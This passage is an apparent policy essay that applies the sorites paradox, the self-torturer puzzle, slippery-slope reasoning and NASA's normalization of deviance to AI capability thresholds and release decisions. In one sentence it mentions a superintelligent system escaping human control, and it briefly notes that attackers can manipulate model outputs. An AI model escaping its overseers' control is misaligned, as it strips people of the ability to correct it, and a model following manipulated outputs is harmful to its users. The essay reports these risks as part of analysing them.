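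Degrees of truth differ from probabilities. If a developer thought that each model had a 95 per cent chance of being safe given that the previous one was, the chance that model 21 was safe would be 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 per cent. That figure would reflect the developer's ignorance, and better tests could change it. A degree of truth is supposed to remain even when the developer knows everything about the model. In both cases, ignoring a small shortfall at each step leads to a large error after twenty steps.

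If safety comes in degrees, a natural policy is to tighten safeguards by degrees as well. *Disorder and Discontinuity in Law and Morality* (2021) argues that this approach runs into difficulty in court cases, because giving in-between cases an in-between treatment requires a judge to rank them at least roughly, which is generally impossible. AI models present a similar problem. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that the ability to find software flaws and the ability to turn them into attacks improve at different rates, so one model may be better at the first and another at the second, with no obvious way to tell which is more dangerous. A company can avoid some of this difficulty by restricting each function separately instead of giving the model a single score.

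### Changing one's mind along the way

In 1994, Diana Raffman considered what happens when a person judges the models one after another. At some point the person switches from "safe" to "not safe", and Raffman suggests that their view of the recent models then changes too. If they switch at model 13, they are now inclined to call models 12 and 11 unsafe as well, despite having just called them safe. They therefore never treat two neighbours differently from a single point of view. The tolerance premise seems true because it is true of any two neighbours considered together, but the argument works only if we overlook the change of viewpoint. Stewart Shapiro developed a related account in 2006, combining shifts of context with a version of supervaluationism.

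Critics reply that this explains only how people behave, whereas the original puzzle is about the models themselves, which would form the same series if nobody ever judged them. That is fair, but the account is still useful in practice. A company that decides a new model is dangerous should look again at the previous one, which may already have millions of users. If the company still considers the previous model safe, it should be able to say what makes the difference. If it no longer does, it can extend the new safeguards to that model, unless it has published the weights.

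Raffman later proposed that a vague word has several permissible stopping places. A speaker going down a list of ages may stop calling ballerinas "old" at 33 or at 32 without making a mistake, but that choice doesn't bind anyone else. A safety framework needs a binding choice, because it has to settle in advance where the company will stop.

### Comparing two models and classifying one

*Classificatory Sorites, Probabilistic Supervenience, and Rule-Making* (Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov, 2015) separates two puzzles that people often confuse. One is about judging whether two things are the same, and the other is about putting a single thing into a category.

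Two things can each be close to a third without being close to each other. If we call two numbers "the same" when they differ by no more than 0.5, then 0 is the same as 0.4, and 0.4 is the same as 0.8, but 0 is not the same as 0.8. Likewise, tests may fail to separate each model from the next and still easily separate the first from the last. But if every model goes into the same category as its neighbour, the first and last models must share a category too.

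Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov then ask how people actually classify things. Someone might sort numbers between 0 and 1 into "close to 1" and "not close to 1". If she always gives the same answer for the same number, and never calls one number "close to 1" and a larger one "not close to 1", she must have a cut-off. Ten well-chosen questions would locate it to within a thousandth. This goes against Williamson, because anyone can find her sharp boundary.

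Real people are less consistent, and may call a number "close to 1" on Monday but not on Tuesday. So the probability of each answer changes along the series. Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov compare this with a big rusty balance. When the balance is close to tipping, one extra atom can slightly raise the probability that it will, even though it seems absurd that an atom could tip it. The tolerance premise fails for these probabilities, because a probability that didn't change at any step could never get from 0 to 1.

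Suppose a developer asked 100 reviewers whether each of the 21 models was dangerous. If none said yes for model 1 and all said yes for model 21, the number saying yes would have to rise by an average of five per step, even if each reviewer insisted that no single step made a difference. The survey would show where opinion starts to shift, but not whether the models were dangerous, since all 100 reviewers could share the same mistake. The developer would still have to decide whether to act when ten reviewers were worried or wait until fifty were.

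That decision requires a rule, and Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov think that such rules are unavoidably arbitrary. The phrase "close to 1" gives no reason to prefer a cut-off of 0.75 to one of 0.75025. They reject the idea that a correct cut-off must exist before anyone chooses it, and compare it to thinking that a newborn baby already has a right name because it will be named one day. They argue that people find the sorites persuasive partly because they assume that if there is no reason to draw a line in any particular place, it can't be drawn at all. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) concludes that current methods do not seem refined enough to set precise thresholds for when an ability becomes a realistic threat. A company therefore has good reason not to claim that it has discovered the right threshold, but it can still adopt one.

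### Why an arbitrary line can be worth keeping

Capability thresholds are less arbitrary than the cut-off for "close to 1", because they have a purpose. Kolber (2021), in *Line Drawing in the Dark*, imagines a hundred women standing in order of height and someone who must decide where "tall" begins. The task makes little sense until we know whether the tall women are needed to reach a high shelf or to play professional basketball. Similarly, a threshold that triggers light monitoring can reasonably be lower than one that stops a release. The purpose narrows the choice to a range, and only the exact point within that range is arbitrary.

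Lawmakers often have to draw a line through a gradual change. A person is no wiser on her eighteenth birthday than on the day before, but most countries let her vote from that day. Testing every teenager's maturity would be expensive, and officials could abuse their power to decide who passed. A fixed age is predictable and applies the same rule to everyone. These are good reasons to set a line somewhere in the late teens and keep to it, even though nobody can show that eighteen is better than eighteen and a month.

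Leaving the rule vague doesn't avoid the arbitrariness. Asgeirsson's *The Influence of the Sorites Paradox in Practical Philosophy* describes an example by the legal philosopher Timothy Endicott. The law requires trials to take place "within a reasonable time", and a series of otherwise identical defendants have each waited one day longer than the last. At some point a court has to try one defendant and release the next, although a single day makes no difference to what is reasonable. A fixed limit would also treat the two differently, but they would know the limit beforehand. Endicott himself is more favourable to vague laws, because a precise rule can give results that don't fit the reasons for having it.

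Legal systems therefore use both kinds of rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* contrasts speed limits with laws against careless driving, which takes too many forms for one measurement to capture. Legal philosophers disagree about what judges do in borderline cases. Ronald Dworkin thought there was almost always a right answer, while H.L.A. Hart thought the law sometimes leaves the choice to the judge. On Hart's view, a safety committee that rules on a borderline model is partly making the rule it applies. It should then publish the ruling and treat it as a precedent, as many courts do, so that it can't quietly decide the next similar case the other way.

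*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes a tripwire for cyber capabilities, which a model sets off by completing the AI Security Institute's simulated network attack even once. No model released before 2026 had done so, and the paper argues that the difference between never and sometimes is harder to dispute than a chosen percentage. The tripwire is meant as a minimum standard, and decisions about release would need further evidence. But choosing the number of attempts still amounts to choosing a percentage, because it determines how low a success rate the test is likely to detect. A model that succeeds in 1 per cent of attempts has about a 90 per cent chance of failing ten times in a row, but it will probably succeed at least once in a hundred attempts.

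A serious objection to any arbitrary line is that it seems to lose its authority over cases just past it. Driving at 31 miles an hour is hardly more dangerous than driving at 30, so a driver may wonder why the limit should bind her at 31. The usual answer is that the limit is useful only if people don't reopen the question on every journey. If she may drive at 31 because it is so close to 30, then anyone may drive at 32 because it is so close to 31, and so on.

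The objection has more force when the consequences change abruptly at the line. Kolber recommends "smoothing" the law where possible, for example by making a penalty grow gradually with the offence. Developers could do the same by restricting more functions as a model's scores rise. They would then have less reason to argue about whether a model was one point above or below the line.

A company can also change its own threshold, whereas drivers can't change the speed limit. If a threshold of 50 on some test is arbitrary, then 51 is just as good, and the company can move it there when a model scores 50.5. After twenty such changes the threshold is 70, although no single change seemed important. Each change applies the tolerance premise to the threshold itself. To prevent this, *What Makes an Evaluation Useful* (2025) recommends agreeing on thresholds when designing a test, not debating them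 during the evaluation. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that thresholds should be specific enough for different evaluators with the same resources to reach the same verdict. These measures make it harder to change the threshold unnoticed, though they don't make the chosen figure less arbitrary.

### "This model is hardly different from the last"

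Saying that a new model is only slightly more capable than the last one compares the two models, but doesn't classify the new one as safe or unsafe. The comparison can help with that if the company also knows how far the last model was from the threshold. If the threshold is 50 and the last model scored 30, a new model that scores 32 is still well below it. Ten such steps would reach the threshold, so the company can't keep repeating this argument without measuring again.

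If the last model was a borderline case, its similarity to the new one is no reason to call the new one safe, and may equally be a reason to worry about both. Suppose a model's ExploitGym score fell midway between those of GPT-5.6 Cyber, which OpenAI rated High, and Astra, which it rated Critical. OpenAI could argue that the model hardly differs from GPT-5.6 Cyber and rate it High, while a critic could argue that it hardly differs from Astra and is therefore Critical.

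## Can every release be reasonable and the whole sequence a mistake?

The sorites argument is about when a word such as "safe" stops applying, so a company could try to avoid it by asking only whether releasing the next model would do more good than harm. But the philosopher Warren Quinn described a man who asks much the same question about his own life, seems to answer it correctly every time, and ends up in agony.

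### The self-torturer

Quinn's *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990) describes a man who wears an electric device. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), the device has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000 (excruciating pain). Each step up adds so little current that he cannot feel the difference. Once a week he may try out all the settings, then he returns to his own and decides whether to move up by one. Each move earns him $10,000, but he can never permanently return to a lower setting.

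Each move seems worth making, because he is paid for a change he can't feel. But after a thousand moves he has ten million dollars and would gladly give it all back to be free of the pain.

His preferences are circular. He would rather stop at setting 1 than at 0, at 2 than at 1, and so on up to 1,000, but he would rather stop at 0 than at 1,000. Preferences are normally transitive, so someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water also prefers tea to water. If his were transitive, he would prefer 1,000 to 0. He has no favourite setting, because whichever one he picks, there is another he likes better.

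Quinn thought most of us resemble this man. One more bite of food gives us pleasure and won't make us look fatter, but many bites will.

In *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, Tenenbaum and Raffman (2012) describe a variant of Quinn's case in which the man forgets each move after making it. He thinks his pain comes from an accidental injury and has no reason to expect another offer. We would hardly call him irrational for taking the money each time, even though he ends up in the same agony. Quinn's man has no such excuse, because he knows how he got to his present setting and what offers are still to come. A company that reviews each model without looking at the models before and after it is choosing to ignore the kind of information that the forgetful man lacks.

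### Are unnoticeable differences real?

One response is that the man is wrong to prefer every move. If he would refuse ten million dollars for a life at setting 1,000, the thousand moves together harm him more than the money benefits him. At least one move must therefore do more harm than its payment makes up for, whether or not he can feel the harm.

Arntzenius and McCarthy (1997), in *Self torture and group beneficence*, suggested how the self-torturer could detect increases in pain too small to notice from one setting to the next. He tries the settings many times in different orders and describes the pain each time. He might call one setting "moderately painful" on 3.7 per cent of occasions and the next on 4 per cent. Since he describes the first and last settings very differently, these frequencies must change somewhere between them. He should take the changes as evidence that higher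 settings hurt more, and stop when another $10,000 no longer makes up for the extra pain he expects.

Tenenbaum and Raffman answer that he may care only about how he feels now, regardless of how he would describe a setting on other occasions. They also point out that the puzzle remains even if he can notice each increase in pain, because a large sum of money for a slight increase still seems a good bargain at every step.

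Their first answer may work for pain, but it doesn't work for the harms that concern AI developers, because those can increase without anyone feeling the difference. If a model raises the yearly chance of a deadly attack from 3.7 to 4 per cent, more people will die on average, even if no test can detect the change.

Tenenbaum and Raffman also consider a smoker. Suppose each cigarette has the same small chance of causing cancer, independently of the others, and gives the same pleasure. The smoker then faces the same trade-off every time, so standard theories of rational choice seem to allow only smoking every cigarette or smoking none. Tenenbaum and Raffman find this implausible, because it seems reasonable to smoke a few and quit.

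AI releases might be like this too. If each release had an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, twenty releases would have an 18 per cent chance of causing at least one. A board might approve every release and still be appalled by the combined risk. But it should compare that risk with the benefits of all twenty releases, not just one. If later models bring less benefit than earlier ones, the board has an ordinary reason to stop after a few. If they bring just as much, it should reconsider either its approval of the individual releases or its horror at the combined risk.

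### Plans and vague projects

Quinn's solution was for the man to choose a reasonable stopping point before he starts and keep to it, even though he will want to make one more move when he gets there. The philosopher Michael Bratman similarly argued that the man should keep to his plan if he can expect to regret abandoning it. Someone who planned to stop at setting 25 and went on to 26 would have little reason to stick to any later decision to stop, and could expect to continue to the highest setting.

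Tenenbaum and Raffman see nothing irrational about the man stopping at setting 26 if it is still acceptable and he prefers it to 25. A rational person knows that the last setting is unacceptable, so he can be confident that he will stop before it without having planned exactly where.

In their own solution, they compare the man's situation to writing a book. No particular minute of work is necessary, since the author could always read one more newspaper article and still finish. But an author who reads another article every time she would prefer to will never finish. They call the book a vague project, meaning that there is no definite moment at which she completes it. The project requires her to do enough work overall, and it permits her to work at a given moment even when she would rather do something else and could skip that moment without harm.

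The man's wish for a life fairly free of pain is also a vague project, so he may refuse the money at some point even though the next move would not noticeably increase his pain. He must stop before the pain becomes unacceptable, but not so early that he fails in his other project of making money. On this view, a series of choices can be irrational even though no single choice in it is irrational.

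In *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, Elson replies that vague projects give us no reason to revise the standard theory if they merely produce new examples of the sorites paradox. He argues that Tenenbaum and Raffman fail to show that the self-torturer is more than such an example. A blog post, *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016), objects that our interest in avoiding pain is graded, not vague, because we want as little pain as possible rather than just to keep it below some blurry limit.

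The post's objection is convincing for harm from AI, since nobody aims to keep the number of deaths below a vague figure. But Tenenbaum and Raffman are right that someone can stop sensibly without finding the one correct place to stop. The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou reaches a similar conclusion by having the man rank groups of settings. Even if his preferences among single settings are circular, he can tell that some settings are excellent and others terrible, and rationality requires him to avoid ending up at a terrible one.

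### Nineteen releases

To see when a developer faces this puzzle, suppose each release brings a benefit of 1 and release *n* does harm of 0.1 × *n*. The first model does harm of 0.1 and the tenth does harm of 1. The harms add up, so the total net benefit after *N* releases is *N* − 0.05 × *N* × (*N* + 1).

| Releases so far | Harm from the latest model | Total net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
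| 5 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 7 | 0.7 | 4.2 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 4.5 |
| 12 | 1.2 | 4.2 |
| 15 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 19 | 1.9 | 0 |
| 20 | 2.0 | −1.0 |

If the company knows these figures, there is no puzzle. It should stop after nine or ten releases, because the eleventh does harm of 1.1 for a benefit of 1. Budolfson (2024), in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*, compares this reasoning to the standard economics of pollution. The first units of pollution may be worth accepting for what they let us produce, but at some point one more unit does more harm than the extra production is worth.

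The total changes little near its peak. A company that stops anywhere between the seventh and the twelfth release gets at least 4.2 of the possible 4.5, so it doesn't need to find the exact optimum. But the small differences also make it tempting to continue. Budolfson imagines someone at the best setting who gets a single chance to move up one more setting for money. Accepting seems reasonable, because the gain is large and the extra pain seems insignificant. Similarly, an eleventh release would reduce the total by only 0.1, which hardly matters if the company stops there. Nine releases beyond the tenth, however, would reduce the total to zero.

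Now suppose the company doesn't know the harms, and its tests detect only differences of 0.5 or more. Neighbouring models differ by 0.1, so each new model looks exactly as harmful as the last. If the company asks only whether a model is noticeably worse than its predecessor, the puzzle returns, because the answer will be no for model 11, model 19 and every model after that.

But these tests can distinguish models that are five releases apart. If the company compares each new model with model 1, it first notices a difference at model 6. If it then compares new models with model 6, it notices the next difference at model 11. These two differences add up to at least 1, so model 11 does at least that much more harm than model 1, which cancels model 11's whole benefit. The company can therefore stop after ten releases with the full 4.5, even though its tests have never distinguished one model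 from the next.

This method fails with much coarser tests. If they registered only differences of 2, the first model to look worse than model 1 would be model 21, and the twenty releases before it would already have done more harm than good. Another problem is that real tests measure abilities, which the company has to translate into expected harm. They may also give models 6 and 11 the same perfect score once they are saturated.

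### Learning and turning back

Unlike the man in Quinn's example, who can try every setting before he decides, a developer can't test model 19 while it is still building model 10. This limitation is part of the case for gradual release.

Budolfson argues that even the self-torturer needs to learn as he goes. He can't learn by trying a setting for a moment what it is like to live with that pain for years, or how much he will value the money by then. He may not recognise the best settings with confidence until he has passed most of them. So a stopping point chosen at the start would be largely a guess, and a developer that promised in advance to release exactly nine models would be guessing too.

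This is a serious problem for a rigid plan, but Budolfson thinks Bratman's version may handle it, because the man can revise his plan when he learns something that he won't regret acting on. White's *The Problem of Self-Torture* (2015) also examines when it is rational to revise one's earlier intentions. Evidence that model 10 has done less harm than expected is a good reason for a developer to continue beyond a planned stopping point. It is not a good reason that model 11 is only slightly more capable than model 10, because the developer already knew its steps would be small when it made the plan.

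A developer may also be able to reverse some releases. By the fifteenth release in the example, the total has fallen from 4.5 to 3. If models do harm for as long as people use them, a company that runs them on its own computers can withdraw models 11 to 15 and prevent further losses. It can't undo the harm they have already done or recall published weights, and a criminal who has learned a technique from a model still knows it after the model is withdrawn.

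The example also adds each model's harm to that of all earlier ones, as if old models stay in use. This fits published weights that remain in circulation, but it overstates the total harm if a company switches off each model when it releases the next.

### When other people pay

Unlike the self-torturer, who feels the pain himself, an AI company may receive most of the benefit from a release while other people suffer much of the harm.

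Suppose the company in the example gets the whole benefit but bears only half of the harm. Its share of the harm from the nineteenth model is 0.95 and its benefit is 1, so even that release is worthwhile for the company. After nineteen releases it has gained 9.5, and everyone else has lost 9.5. This can happen even if the company measures all the harms perfectly and makes no mistake about its own interests, so better tests would not change its decision. A law that made it pay for the harm to others would, much as a pollution tax can make a factory owner take account of the neighbours. In reality customers also benefit, often greatly, but the victims of a cyberattack may not be customers.

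Making companies pay for harm is difficult when nobody can tell whose model caused it. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a thousand torturers who each torture one victim by turning up a dial a thousand times. They then switch to a new method, in which each torturer presses a button that turns up all thousand victims' dials by one notch. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes any victim's pain noticeably worse.

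Parfit thought that the torturers still act wrongly, because an act can be wrong if it has effects that nobody can perceive, or if it is one of a set of acts that together do great harm. If twenty companies each release a model that makes fraud slightly more convincing, none of them is excused merely because no victim would have noticed the difference its own model made.

A company might reply that its release makes no difference at all, because a competitor is about to release an equally capable model. This is a better defence than the torturers have, since each of them does add some current, but it depends on a factual claim that could be false. Since the leading company changes so often, one that stops alone may only delay the harm. Even so, a delay helps if software companies use it to fix flaws.

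Competition can lead to the same bad result even when the companies together bear all the harm. Suppose two companies each suffer half of it, and whichever releases a model gets the benefit. Model 11 then gives its maker a benefit of 1 and a harm of 0.55, while the other company suffers 0.55 and gains nothing. If the first company holds back, the second can release the model instead. Each has an incentive to keep going until the nineteenth release, by which point their combined net gain from all the releases is zero. If both had stopped after the tenth, it would have been 4.5.

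A personal plan like Quinn's cannot solve this, because a company that keeps to its stopping point can't make its competitor stop. A binding agreement or a law could make both stop. The example therefore supports Amodei's request that Congress impose waiting periods on every leading developer. It also helps explain why Anthropic stopped promising to pause regardless of what its competitors do. That change made the policy easier for Anthropic to keep, but if every company adopted the same exception, each could justify continuing by pointing to the others.

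### Harm that no single release causes

In the example, each model has its own harm, which a company could in principle measure separately. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, considers a case where this is much harder. Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause human extinction or permanently destroy humanity's ability to thrive. A decisive risk is the possibility of one abrupt, enormous event, such as a superintelligent system escaping human control. An accumulative risk comes from many smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until a further event causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

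Her illustration is set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made it hard for people to agree on basic facts. Criminals exploit insecure household devices, governments watch their citizens closely, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of pre-2025 jobs. AI-driven cyberattacks then cut power on three continents. Markets crash, distrust hinders the response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

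The harm a new model does in this story depends on how much other systems have already weakened society. A company could miss this if it tested each model in isolation, however carefully. Even the running total in the example could mislead it. Suppose society collapses if total harm exceeds 8. After twelve releases, the harm is 7.8 and the net benefit still looks healthy at 4.2, but the thirteenth release raises the harm to 9.1.

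OpenAI's capability thresholds don't cover propaganda, so a model could make propaganda much more effective without crossing any of them. Kasirzadeh proposes that separate bodies monitor different parts of society and share what they find, as financial regulators do when they look for risks to the whole system. This monitoring would complement the central oversight of the most advanced models that she thinks decisive risks require.

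The story shows how such a collapse could happen, but not how likely it is. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out. She answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the spread of Covid-19 showed. That is a good reason to expect trouble to spread quickly, but it doesn't show that recovery would be impossible. She also considers the objection that nobody could track so many small effects, and replies that this complexity makes her account more realistic and is a reason for better monitoring and simulations. She may be right, but a realistic account doesn't provide a workable measure of how close society is to collapse.

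The theory also requires a smaller final trigger than the one in her story. A model that could help attackers cut off power on three continents might well cross OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Safeguards at that threshold could therefore prevent the collapse she describes, though they would not reduce the distrust and unemployment that made society so fragile. If an ordinary storm or bank failure could set off the same collapse, no threshold for a single model would help.

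## When is a slippery-slope objection to a release sound?

Kasirzadeh worries about harm that builds up over many releases. A critic can also object that a release, though harmless by itself, will make the company more willing to release the next model, and so on until it releases one it should have held back. Logic textbooks often list such slippery-slope arguments among the fallacies, but lawyers and legislators use them constantly.

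Mayo's *The Role Of Slippery Slope Arguments In Public Policy Debates* builds on terms that the legal scholar Frederick Schauer introduced in 1985. The "instant case" is the decision people face now, and the "danger case" is the later decision the critic fears. The critic concedes that the instant case is acceptable in itself and objects only because it makes the danger case more likely. For an AI company, the instant case might be selling a borderline model with good safeguards, and the danger case might be selling a model that clearly helps amateurs make weapons, with safeguards that don't work.

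### Three objections that sound alike

Some critics argue there is no principled place to stop. This is the sorites argument again, and the literature survey *Slippery Slope Arguments* reports wide agreement that it is invalid.

A causal slippery-slope argument is a prediction. Volokh, in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), defines a slippery slope as any situation in which decision A makes it materially more likely that others will bring about decision B. One of his examples is gun registration. Anyone can tell registration from confiscation, but a government with a list of gun owners can confiscate guns without searching every house, so registration may make confiscation more likely. Pointing out that a line can be drawn between the two does not answer a critic who doubts that the people in charge later will draw it.

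The precedent version is the prediction that people will cite today's decision as a reason for tomorrow's. Walton (2015), in *The Basic Slippery Slope Argument*, counts it as a separate type, and *Precedent Slippery Slopes* (2023) examines why it is often strong in common-law courts. Those courts generally have to follow earlier rulings, but a company's safety committee doesn't, so an earlier decision affects later ones only if the committee's members find it persuasive. For AI releases, precedent is therefore best treated as one causal mechanism among several.

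The strength of a causal slippery-slope argument depends on how likely its prediction is, so the argument is not a fallacy as such. Mayo contrasts hysterical warnings about dancing with reasonable warnings that cocaine corrupts people. According to The Incidental Economist, Schauer thought many slippery-slope claims were exaggerated. It gives the example of income tax, which a government could in theory set at 100 per cent but has no incentive to raise that far.

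Volokh asks how good A is, how bad B is, and how likely A is to lead to B. Suppose A is a release with a benefit of 1 and B is a danger case with a harm of 50. If the release raises the probability of the danger case from 10 to 11 per cent, its expected harm is 0.01 × 50 = 0.5, and the release is worthwhile. If it raises the probability to 13 per cent, the expected harm is 1.5 and the company should hold the model back. Only the increase counts, so a critic who shows that disaster is 40 per cent likely has no slippery-slope objection to this release if disaster would be just as likely without it.

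Walton's definition is stricter than Volokh's. It requires a grey zone, with edges nobody can locate in advance, in which the person loses the ability to stop. A new heroin user, for example, can't tell which dose will make her an addict. AI companies don't seem to have lost control in this way, since both OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work in autumn 2026. A company does lose control of a model when it publishes the weights, but everyone can identify when that happens. A critic of an ordinary release therefore has to rely on Volokh's weaker claim and explain how one release makes a worse one more likely.

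### Precedent

A precedent is most dangerous when the reason behind it is vague. On his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh imagines a court that allows universities to ban racial, sexual and religious slurs because the benefits outweigh the costs. That reasoning is loose enough that a later court could use it to justify a ban on serious arguments about sex or religion, even if supporters of the first ruling promised it never would.

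If a company justifies a release by saying "this model is hardly more capable than the last", it could use the same reason for nearly any release in a long series. But if its reason is "this model failed five tests that any dangerous model would pass", that reason doesn't support releasing a later model that passes them. A critic can therefore often judge how strong a precedent a release will set from the reason the company gives.

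If precedent has loosened a company's standards, we would expect the company to reuse the reasoning from earlier decisions in cases it would once have rejected. The clearest example of precedent so far is one for caution. Anthropic activated safeguards for Opus 4 as a precaution, and OpenAI later did the same for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex. The companies may have influenced each other, or they may have reached the same solution because they had the same problem.

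### Lower costs

Building a model and its safeguards is expensive, but giving more people access afterwards may require little more than adding them to a list of approved users. A critic could fairly say that OpenAI's restricted release of Astra's most advanced cyber functions makes a general release cheaper.

The lower cost matters if OpenAI widens access because a competitor has caught up, without new evidence that the safeguards work. The slippery-slope objection is then sound, but it fails if OpenAI waits for such evidence before each extension.

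Precautions can also become less burdensome. Once a company has built classifiers for one model, it can adapt them for the next. The burden is falling if equally thorough monitoring later needs less than the 20 per cent extra computing power that OpenAI estimated in August 2026.

### Changed attitudes

The Volokh Conspiracy's *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes* explains that people often infer from a rule's existence that the reasons for it are sound. Customers and officials might similarly conclude from Astra's release that models with critical cyber capabilities are safe to sell, even though OpenAI's case for the release depended on Astra's particular safeguards.

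*Slippery Slope Arguments* describes an experiment by Corner, Hahn and Oaksford in which participants decided whether a region deserved the status of an Area of Outstanding Natural Beauty, based on how many species of wild animal lived there. Some said no and then learned that a region with a similar number of species had received the status. A significant number of them changed their minds about the first region.

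The researchers acknowledged that moral decisions may work differently, because the number of species gave participants an exact measure of similarity. But test scores give AI companies a comparable measure, so the experiment may apply better to decisions about capability thresholds than to most moral questions.

A company could test whether its standards are drifting by having two groups of reviewers rate the same model, one after reading only the threshold's wording and the other after also reading the last ten rulings. If the second group is consistently more lenient, past releases have changed what reviewers will accept. If the two groups agree, past releases probably haven't had that effect.

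*Slippery Slope Arguments* points out that people find a slippery-slope argument most convincing when the first step closely resembles the feared outcome, but then they have reason to object to the first step itself. LaFollette, in *Living on a Slippery Slope*, thinks that even when a causal slippery-slope argument is cogent, another argument always makes the same point, usually better. A critic who thinks a borderline model is already too dangerous should say so, and not argue only about its successors.

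### Competition

A release by one company can also weaken another company's standards. Anthropic's rewritten policy, for instance, lets it continue developing a dangerous model if a competitor has already released a comparable one. To confirm that this happens, we would need evidence that a company shortened its tests or dropped a safeguard soon after a competitor's release, and that it did so because of the release. Fast releases alone are weak evidence, because companies in a race would hurry anyway.

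Companies also copy each other's precautions, as OpenAI and Google DeepMind did when they followed Anthropic in adopting safety frameworks. If companies matched each other's restraint as readily as their releases, competition would not make a slide more likely, but a company gives up more by matching restraint than by matching a release.

### The normalization of deviance

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986 after hot gas escaped past the O-rings, rubber seals in its booster rockets. Engineers had seen damage to these seals on earlier flights. But they had used heat-resistant putty as an extra sealant, and the shuttle kept returning safely, so NASA came to treat the problem as an acceptable risk (Columbia Magazine, *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*). The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance.

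Vaughan argues in *System Effects* that the same thing happened before NASA lost the shuttle Columbia in 2003 to damage from a piece of insulating foam. Before both accidents, the warning signs were hard to read. A flight with damage was often followed by one with little or none, so engineers believed they had fixed the problem. Some incidents seemed too unusual to happen again, while others happened so often that they seemed normal. NASA judged new damage against what it had accepted before, so its standard fell without anyone deciding to lower it.

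Before Challenger, the shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster. If every flight had carried a 5 per cent risk, NASA would still have had about a 29 per cent chance of 24 safe flights in a row. AI companies can learn even less from a run of harmless releases, because each new model can do things that the previous ones couldn't.

Everyone at NASA knew about the damage, so Vaughan doesn't blame the accidents on managers hiding bad news. Instead, pressure to keep to the launch schedule left little time to study ambiguous problems, and senior reviewers depended on the project teams for information. NASA's internal safety office depended on the agency for funding, and an independent panel visited only occasionally. AI companies have similar weaknesses, since committees such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group rely heavily on tests by the company's own staff.

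Willison relays an essay by Johann Rehberger, who thinks AI companies are already normalizing deviance, for example by trusting unpredictable model outputs that attackers can sometimes manipulate. The lack of a spectacular disaster would make it easier for them to continue.

To confirm his diagnosis for capability thresholds, we would need to see a warning sign recur and the company change its standard to fit without finding the cause. Anthropic's treatment of its research threshold comes closest, because the company relied on a survey of 16 employees once Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the automated tests. According to a commenter on the online essay *Smokey, This is not ’Nam*, five of the 16 first answered that the model could, or probably could, replace an entry-level worker within three months. Anthropic interviewed those five again, but not the eleven who had said no. The five may have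 misunderstood the question, but so may some of the eleven, and rechecking only the unwelcome answers can lower the number of people who said yes but cannot raise it.

Keeping the standard and fixing the cause would be evidence against normalization. OpenAI's test modelled on the Hugging Face break-in and its shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra are examples. Its slow response to the September alarm, which exceeded its own 30-minute limit, suggests normalization.

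### Are companies testing their models for less time?

In July 2026, some testers said they were getting far less time with models before release, sometimes days instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Researchers also often had to share one connection to the model with other testers, and its usage limits kept them from running large evaluations.

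Better tests are also becoming more expensive. A customer asked Chris Canal's company, EquiStamp, for a harder version of a popular security test, in which models would have to find serious flaws that nobody has published. Canal said he would have to buy such flaws to build it responsibly, at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the governments of Russia and North Korea. If tests need to be larger and harder than before, even a testing period of the same length covers less of what matters.

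This is evidence that testing has become less thorough, but it doesn't show how widespread the change is. Axios doesn't name the testers who complained about time, say how many there were, or compare particular models. Testers also depend on access that companies give voluntarily. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers therefore "have to stay on their good side", which could make them reluctant to complain publicly.

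Companies could settle much of this by publishing the date outside testers received each model, how much they could use it, and whether the company changed the model afterwards. A steady decline in outside testing across comparable releases would support the objection. It wouldn't show that earlier releases caused the decline, since higher computing costs or competition could also explain it.

There was also pressure for more testing that summer. In late June, OpenAI announced that the US government had asked it to stagger its newest model's release to allow time for safety evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*.

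### What a handful of decisions can show

Companies' written commitments and conduct have partly moved in opposite directions. Anthropic gave up its firm promise to pause in February 2026, but then withheld Mythos from the public for months and delayed training its next model. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) says that five leading companies had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union, but that these frameworks have "weak teeth" and sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear rules about who decides.

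The pauses of 2026 count against the idea that companies will release anything once they have started, but they don't rule out a gradual slide. Because the models were becoming more dangerous, the companies could be taking more precautions than in 2025 and still be less careful relative to the risk. Several of OpenAI's measures followed an obvious incident. NASA also grounded the shuttle for clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct, but kept flying with the ambiguous problems that eventually destroyed two shuttles. OpenAI's announcement in August that it could not rule out critical capabilities in Astra is better evidence of caution, because the danger was still ambiguous.

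Even a careful count would be inconclusive. Suppose a company makes ten decisions about its standards, five just after loosening a rule and five just after tightening one. It loosens a rule in three of the first five cases and one of the other five. If the four loosenings were distributed at random among the ten decisions, a difference at least this large in the direction of a slippery slope would still occur about 26 per cent of the time. Volokh chose not to rely on historical case studies for the related reason that we can rarely tell whether one legal change caused another or whether the second would have happened anyway.

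### Do agreed red lines dissolve into disputes?

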